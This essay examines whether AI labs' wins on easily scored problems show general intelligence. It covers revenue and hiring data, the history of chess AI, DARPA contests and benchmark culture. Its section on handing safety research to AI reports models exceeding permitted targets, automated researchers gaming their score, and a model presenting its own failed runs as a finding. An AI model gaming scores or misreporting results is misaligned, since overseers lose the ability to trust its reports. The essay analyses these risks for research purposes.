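Here n is the number of words or word fragments in the sentence, and p is the probability the model gave to each. The surprise is about 1.39 if every word has a probability of 25%, and twice that, 2.77, if every word has a probability of 6.25%. The authors' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising as the models' own.

A model assigns high probability to its own sentences, so Sui also used measures that subtract how likely a sentence would be without the story before it. The models still kept closer to what the story had already set up. The gap was wider for models trained as assistants or reasoners than for the pretrained versions they came from. This fits the worry that training for clear, correct answers makes fiction duller. But assistant training includes people's preferences as well as checkable rewards, and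 Sui's comparison doesn't separate their effects.

A sentence of random words would score highest for surprise, so surprising writing isn't necessarily good. Sui found that more surprising writing tended to receive higher quality scores, but the gains were smaller at the top of the range. The result is good evidence that the models' writing differs from that of professional writers, but weaker evidence about how much readers would mind the difference.

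### Revenue, hiring and merged code

In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that AI's economic impact seemed "dramatically behind" its test results. He linked this gap to heavy practice, like that of the first student in his analogy. AI companies' revenue has grown a great deal since then. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the AI writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it reached $100 billion by July. AI experts had also expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

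Revenue is the best broad evidence for the labs' view. A lab can't prepare for it the way it can prepare for a benchmark, because customers choose their own tasks and can stop paying. If high scores had come only from preparing for tests, sales on this scale would be hard to explain.

Revenue is much weaker evidence of generality. A model could earn $100 billion by being excellent at programming and mediocre at everything else, or by being moderately useful for almost any office job. Revenue also doesn't show how much of the output customers had to correct, or how many companies were paying in the hope of benefits they had not yet seen.

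Evidence from those customers is mixed. Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, summarises a survey in which 78% of firms said they used AI. Their executives estimated that it had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over three years, with almost no net effect on employment. They expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. These are executives' impressions, and a three-year average would hide much of the effect of models released in the past few months.

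*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) found a clearer effect in job advertisements. Tsyvinski measured each US public company's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price moved with their weekly use, then compared this with later hiring in 34.8 million advertisements. Companies one standard deviation more exposed to agents had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower over nine. The slowdown was concentrated in jobs below senior level. AI use in general had no significant relation to hiring once Tsyvinski accounted for agents.

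One would expect this if agents had started to do some of the work of junior staff. It would also happen if companies held back on hiring because they expected agents to do that work soon, or if the exposed companies had some other reason to hire less. In each case, the effect extends beyond the AI companies' own sales figures.

To study what developers achieve with agents, Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that about 500 contributors made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of the days they worked, contributors produced changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. The project had merged all of this code, so METR's objection to test scores does not apply. However, AI models estimated the hours, and people at OpenAI who work on a coding agent presumably know better than most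 how to use one.

### Handing over safety research

The belief that ability generalises matters most in alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Labs plan to hand much of this work to AI. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team, co-led by Sutskever, to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human one. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research*, reports that OpenAI has since met its goal of an "automated research intern", and that its coding agents log 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

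The case for automating safety research starts with speed. If AI does a growing share of the research that makes models more capable, people working unaided on safety will struggle to keep up, but a laboratory can run thousands of copies of a good model. Reading an experiment's code and results also usually takes less time than doing the experiment. Some safety work can be scored, too. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their permitted target. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An automated researcher could use a test like this to compare many training methods.

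But people most want to know how a model will behave in situations that no test has covered, including ones where it has much more power than before. A maintainer can reject bad code after reading it, but a bad alignment method may look fine until a model trained with it does serious harm, so a laboratory has few chances to learn from its mistakes. A successful method and one that only teaches a model to do well on safety tests could produce the same results for a long time.

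AI may also speed up research on making models more capable more than research on making them safe. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it does not show that models are improving equally fast at vague ones. Deciding whether a model is safe is a vague task, unlike raising its programming score. If AI helps less with safety research, that research could fall further behind even as it speeds up.

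Anthropic tried a direct version of the plan in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers as a guide, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Each method gets an exact score, the share of the strong model's potential improvement that it achieves, and the copies scored far higher than human researchers had. This is strong evidence that AI can do alignment research when the research has a score. But the trial also showed the risk of relying on the score. The best method brought no clear improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models, and some of the copies found ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

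One of Epoch's tasks shows what can go wrong without an exact score. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, but it set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In a safety experiment that counts how often a model does something harmful, the same mistake could make a dangerous model look safe, because a run that stops before the model has done anything would count as good behaviour. A careful human reviewer would probably catch this mistake in one experiment, but would find it much harder to catch across thousands.

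The plan also depends on whether good behaviour carries over from the situations in which a model learned it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) reports some encouraging evidence. Older Claude models were trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and their misbehaviour fell to about zero in a separate test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. The training was about someone else's choices, so the good behaviour carried over to a different kind of situation. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well.

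Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well, improving the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Sutskever described the same problem in programming, and it is a reason to be cautious about any safety score that a laboratory has trained towards. OpenAI's 0% result would be more reassuring if Astra had also stayed within its limits in tests that looked quite different.

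Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found some kinds of training that carried over in their experiments, while Lindsey described how such training often turns out. Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour looks more promising than training it on test cases, but neither account justifies assuming that the training will carry over to every situation.

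Automated alignment research would be one of those situations. A model that had learned to be honest with users might still leave an awkward result out of a research report, especially if its training had rewarded successful experiments. Readers of the report would be relying on the kind of transfer that the research was supposed to establish.

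## How choosing easily scored problems shaped the field

When Anthropic tested automated alignment researchers, it gave them a problem with an exact score. AI labs chose the same kind of problem for most of their famous wins, which limits how much anyone can learn from those wins. A lab that takes on only problems that suit its methods can build an impressive record even if the methods don't work elsewhere. Researchers were choosing problems this way long before today's labs existed, and the habit has influenced which methods they study and what they count as progress.

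### How much a win should change anyone's mind

Suppose someone thinks a laboratory's methods are equally likely to be general, so that they work on most kinds of problem, or narrow, so that they work only where answers are easy to score. A win should change the odds as follows:

**odds after the win = odds before × P(win if general) / P(win if narrow)**

The table applies this to two problems, using invented probabilities. The last two columns give the updated chance that the methods are general, starting from 50%.

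| How the laboratory picked the problem | P(win if general) | P(win if narrow) | After a win | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Because it is easy to score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% | 25% |
| Without regard to scoring | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% | 31% |

The first win proves little because narrow methods would probably have won too. A failure on the same problem would be more informative, since general methods should rarely fail there. About seven independent wins of the first kind would count for as much as one of the second kind. Chess, shogi and Go have so much in common that AlphaZero's three wins count for much less than three separate tests.

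Nobody knows the real probabilities. Estimating them for a particular win would require knowing why the lab picked the problem, how much of its work was useful only for that problem, and how often narrow methods succeed on similar problems.

There is some evidence on the last point, and it differs from win to win. Go always had an exact score, yet Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, still described the best Go programs as no better than advanced amateurs. Decades of specialised work had failed, so 0.7 would be far too high for Go. At the 2025 mathematical olympiad, by contrast, specialised Lean systems did about as well as OpenAI's general language model. The score alone was therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's method was general, and the company had to support that claim by describing how it had built the model.

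Unreported failures can matter even more. Suppose a laboratory tries ten problems, and general methods have a 50% chance of solving each one while narrow methods have a 20% chance. Someone starts out 50% confident that the laboratory's methods are general. Learning only that it solved at least one problem should raise that confidence to 53%, because even narrow methods would solve at least one 89% of the time. If the laboratory reveals how many it solved, the confidence should instead rise to 90% for five of the ten, or fall to 13% for only two.

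In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its 372 results came from about 4,000 problems. It had not given such a figure for its ten results in August. Outsiders know about some abandoned work, such as OpenAI's robotics programme, but a smaller project can end without anyone else hearing of it. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried its Atari program on Go and failed, but only the company's own records could show whether he was right.

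### Chess as AI's fruit fly

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He chose the game because its moves and goal were "sharply defined" and because it was neither trivial nor too hard. When the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod was asked in 1965 to justify spending expensive computer time on chess, he called the game the Drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists breed Drosophila, a fruit fly, because it is easy to keep and produces a new generation in about two weeks. The comparison suggested that chess, too, was easy to experiment on and would teach researchers about intelligence in general.

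Ensmenger, a historian of computing, used research papers, tournament history and articles about hiring to trace what happened instead. Most chess programs came to rely on an algorithm called minimax, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the final positions, and works backwards, assuming each player will choose what is best for them. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can choose between positions worth +3 and −2 to White, and after the second, between +1 and 0. Black will choose the lower number each time, so the moves are worth −2 and 0, and White should play the second.

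Shannon had hoped for programs that examined only the most promising moves, as strong human players do. But minimax programs were reliable and easy to write, and they played better on faster computers. One 1976 version fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. Chess players already had a numerical rating system, so programmers could prove that their programs were improving, which researchers working on language or reasoning could not do as easily. After a minimax program won the first computer championships of the Association for Computing Machinery in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach.

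John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, liked Kronrod's comparison of chess to the fruit fly but was disappointed by the results. In the abstract of a talk, he wrote that computer chess had become "more of a sport than a vehicle for science". His review *AI as Sport* (1997) appeared a month after Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat Kasparov. McCarthy wrote that if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, they would have learned some science, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

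Ensmenger concludes that chess, and minimax in particular, drew AI researchers away from more widely useful ideas. The evidence is strong for computer chess, where one method displaced the others, but weaker for AI as a whole. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes the same decades as a time of many rival research programmes, including logic, models of human thought and systems built from experts' rules. No historical study can establish what researchers would have discovered if they had spent those years on Go.

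Some researchers also thought that chess had taught them something general. In *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence* (Selman, Brooks and colleagues, 1996), Bart Selman of AT&T argued that Deep Blue had shown fast, simple search to be much more effective than clever rules of thumb. He considered this a real result, though he expected many of his colleagues to dislike it. Sutton later drew a similar lesson.

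On the same panel, the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that moderately good results from one approach led researchers to drop other promising ones too soon. He challenged them to build a program that played chess as people do and to test it on Go, where he thought tree search would fail. Brooks was half right, since AlphaGo used tree search but also had to learn how to judge positions.

Ensmenger wrote in 2011 that fruit flies had gained a second use, in the study of wild populations, but that chess had not. Chess arguably gained one six years later, when DeepMind tested a single learning algorithm, AlphaZero, on chess and two other games. Kasparov, writing about AlphaZero in the journal *Science*, argued that chess was still "a laboratory of cognition" even though people could no longer compete with machines.

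### A contest in place of a conversation

Chess researchers drifted towards measurable progress, but in the 1980s the US government began to demand it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had given leading AI researchers millions of dollars a year with few conditions. According to an official history quoted by Koch and Peterson, program managers, who often could not assess the work, judged it by a speaker's "body language, perspiration, and nervousness". By the late 1980s the field had delivered far less than it promised and had lost much of its funding.

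In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Teams would build systems to transcribe speech, and an organiser would test them all on a recording no team had heard. The team whose system got the most words right would win the grant, but every team would have to share its methods. This became the common task method, and most AI benchmarks still use some version of it.

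The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University's system used hand-written rules. The other, from the company BBN, used a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely sounds are to follow one another and to belong to particular words. The statistical system won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system beat the rule-based one easily. The idea behind it dated from the 1960s, but language theorists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering".

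Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, told Koch and Peterson that a colleague had compared the new tests to "being in first grade again". But the contests spread to translation, information retrieval and computer vision. According to Liberman, error rates fell by a fixed percentage each year until they approached a floor, mostly through many small improvements. At 20% a year, for example, an error rate of 40% falls to about 13% in five years.

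The method also shifted the choice of problems to DARPA, which picked tasks with military or commercial value and divided them into parts that a program could score. Researchers whose questions could not be scored this way had no contest to enter. The results could therefore show which speech recogniser was best, but not whether speech recognition was the best route to understanding intelligence.

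### Counting the papers

Koch and Peterson studied how decades of such contests had affected AI research. They interviewed 45 people from government, universities and companies, searched archives, and counted papers on five approaches to AI among 90,000 published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. Until about 2012, several approaches took turns being popular. Then the number of papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, rose sharply, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly flat. Because the whole field was growing fast, the other approaches' share of papers shrank.

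The turning point came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to identify objects in photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled images. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points below any rival's. AlexNet's design was nearly the same as that of a 1989 network, but its makers trained it on graphics processors, which let them increase the number of adjustable weights from about 10,000 to 60 million. Other approaches could not make nearly as much use of the extra data and computing power.

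Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. They argue that when a paper needs a record score to get published, the safest plan is to improve the current best method slightly. A later version of their study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Deep learning was unusually good at raising accuracy, and because it was hard to see how its networks reached their answers, researchers had to rely even more on benchmarks to judge them.

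The paper counts measure the crowding well, but they don't show that benchmarks caused it. Researchers may have moved to deep learning because it worked better, and would have noticed that eventually without a contest. The interviews support the explanation about incentives, though they record only what people remember and believe. Graphics processors and large collections of data were also necessary, since the 1989 network did not take over the field without them.

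Papers used to include learning curves, which plot a system's accuracy against the number of examples it has learned from, but Koch and Peterson found that tables listing only accuracy have largely replaced them. This change is especially relevant to generality because learning curves show how well a system learns from few examples, and that ability is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. In a table of accuracy, a system that needed a million examples can rank above one that needed a thousand.

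Genetics is an older case of crowding, though historians have described it rather than measured it. Ensmenger draws on Robert Kohler's history of fruit-fly research. The fly bred so easily in the laboratory, and supplied so much data on how parents pass on traits, that geneticists concentrated on that question. Embryology, the study of how an egg becomes an animal, received less attention. Researchers also neglected organisms less suited to the laboratory, such as the mould Neurospora.

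Koch and Peterson expect deep learning to spread this pattern to other sciences, because researchers who cannot see how a model works will need benchmarks to decide whether to trust it. However, their figures cover only AI.

They also acknowledge a strong point in the monoculture's favour, that it may be bringing AI closer to the general intelligence the field's founders wanted. A field can build more general systems even as its range of methods shrinks. Conferences in the 1990s covered a much wider range of methods than those in 2018, but no system from the 1990s could write, translate and program as today's language models do.

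RLVR has since made exact scores more important. In DARPA's contests, people used scores to choose which systems to fund, then decided what to try next. RLVR also uses scores to adjust the model millions of times, with no person in between. Tasks without a score were already harder to publish on, and now they are also harder to train on.

### From a score to a claim about intelligence

DARPA's managers used the contest to learn which system transcribed speech best. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how benchmarks later went from a way of comparing systems to a tool that scientists in many fields use to support claims the benchmarks were not designed for.

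In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues examined how researchers design, build and use a small group of influential benchmarks that the field treats as measures of general progress. They found that each benchmark stands in for some common problem that people describe as a milestone on the way to flexible AI, so a record score seems to bring general AI closer. In this position paper, they argue from the benchmarks' design and use and don't test whether high scores go along with wider ability.

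The title comes from a children's book in which the Sesame Street character Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. He finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside, as Bender explains in TechTalks' *Why we must rethink AI benchmarks* (2021). No finite set of categories can cover the whole world, and on this view no finite set of test questions can either.

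The main weakness of AI benchmarks is that nobody draws their tasks at random from the work people do. A small sample can be enough if it is chosen more or less at random, which is why a poll of 1,000 people can describe a country of millions. Benchmark designers choose tasks partly because a program can mark them, which leaves out most of the work where the labs' conclusions about generality are least certain. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) trace the history of competitive testing through three case studies and argue that designers often assemble benchmark data in arbitrary ways that miss much of the task they mean to measure.

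Some of today's benchmark designers are more careful. ARC-AGI has general intelligence in its name, but its makers say that beating it doesn't amount to AGI. Headlines and company announcements don't always include such warnings.

### Publicity, targets and hiring

Public contests attract attention that research papers rarely do, and AI researchers learned early to use them. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day as part of a wider attack on AI. Researchers arranged for him to play a program called MacHack and celebrated when it won, though Dreyfus had never claimed to play well. Ensmenger points out that the game had no bearing on Dreyfus's larger argument, but the researchers used it to deflect criticism for years.

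In the 1970s, when a critical British report led to funding cuts around the world, tournaments let chess programmers show steady progress. IBM later spent millions of dollars on Deep Blue and dismantled it after it had played six games against one opponent. The spending looks aimed more at publicity than at research, although IBM could have had both aims.

The influence of publicity on today's laboratories' choices is harder to show. OpenAI said it chose Dota 2 because it expected to need new algorithms. Playing at the game's main tournament also made the company famous, and Elon Musk used the project to ask Microsoft for cheaper computing. Even when a laboratory chooses a problem for scientific reasons, the publicity can make the next similar project easier to fund.

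Internal targets may have a stronger influence because they affect everyday work. A senior scientist at Apple, who spoke to Koch and Peterson anonymously, said that adding more data and computing power was the path of least resistance. The gains in benchmark scores might shrink, the scientist said, "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough. Interviewees at Google and Microsoft made similar points about large companies. Companies also had the most money to spend. In 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research, while the US government spent just over $6 billion.

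These accounts fit Sutskever's description of teams that take ideas for training from the tests. But all of this evidence is testimony, and outsiders cannot measure how often teams choose what to work on based on a benchmark, because laboratories don't publish the targets they set.

Hiring could strengthen the habit further if people who enjoyed contests when young later choose contests as research problems. The best historical evidence comes from the computer industry of the 1950s and 1960s. Ensmenger found that many early advertisements for programmers asked for skill at chess or music, and that one of IBM's first programmers had won the US Open in chess. A 1965 article on choosing computer staff advised employers to look for people who played chess or enjoyed mathematical puzzles. Employers built the same idea into aptitude tests. So many programmers brought an interest in chess to the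 job that the preference became self-perpetuating.

The evidence from today's laboratories is only anecdotal. Noam Brown built poker programs before joining OpenAI and working on its olympiad model, and the company hired former olympiad medallists to mark the model's proofs. Such cases suggest that people at these laboratories admire contests, but they don't show that medallists steer research towards checkable problems. A laboratory might hire medallists simply because the work requires skill in mathematics and programming. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the projects that medallists propose with those of equally able colleagues who never competed.

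### The case for exact scores

Koch and Peterson describe the researchers who worked without exact scores as divided into camps, each with its own idea of intelligence and no agreed way to settle their disputes. These researchers demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as moving simulated blocks, and promised that the same ideas would work on harder ones, but the ideas usually failed to. In 1957 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40, but because chess games have clear results, everyone could see that he had been wrong and when a machine finally succeeded.

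A shared test also protects researchers from their own preferences. Experts in language were sure that a speech recogniser needed linguistic rules, and they might have gone on believing it if DARPA had relied on peer review instead of a shared test. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma" around neural networks, and he thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might never have accepted it. In protein structure prediction, CASP's blind tests exposed methods that only seemed to work.

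Scores also let outsiders take part. A researcher interviewed by AIhub estimated that perhaps five graduate students could judge a particular paper in detail, while many more people can see from a benchmark result what the paper contributed. An unknown team can therefore win attention without a famous supervisor. One leading researcher recalled that students were simply "in" under DARPA's earlier system if they had studied under the right people.

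Competitors also shared data and methods, which made it easier to build on the previous winner's work. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* observes that machine-learning researchers put their test data on the internet, and says of benchmarks that "they shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, because people who can check their score repeatedly will end up fitting their methods to the test.

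Easily scored problems worked better for measuring large improvements than small ones, because even an exact score can be a noisy measure of which method is better. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine-learning research should value ideas over records, cites studies in which the choice of test set determined which method scored higher, or in which the random numbers used in training affected the score more than the reported gain. AlexNet's ten-point lead was too large for such effects to overturn, but many of the half-point records that followed other breakthroughs may not have been.

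Critics often compare benchmark research to looking for lost keys under a street light because that is where one can see. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, instead applied the comparison to researchers who kept to methods they could analyse mathematically and ignored ones that worked better. Every research field works on what its tools let it study, whether those tools are a theory, a convenient animal or a score.

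Starting with easily scored problems is normal in science. On the 1996 panel that Selman chaired, Thomas Dean of Brown University recommended that AI researchers study a very simple planning problem, which he called the hydrogen atom of planning. He wanted them to work at the same time on a wider range of planning problems, which he compared to the periodic table. Physicists could trust what they had learned from hydrogen only after testing it on atoms they hadn't chosen for their simplicity.

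AI's nearest equivalent is a test such as the Remote Labor Index, which uses slow and expensive human judgment so that it can include animation and architecture. Its projects still needed a clear brief and files to deliver, so scoring still affected which projects were included. But such a varied set of projects should be harder for narrow methods than a board game, so the rise in scores from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is better evidence of generality than another perfect score in a mathematics contest.
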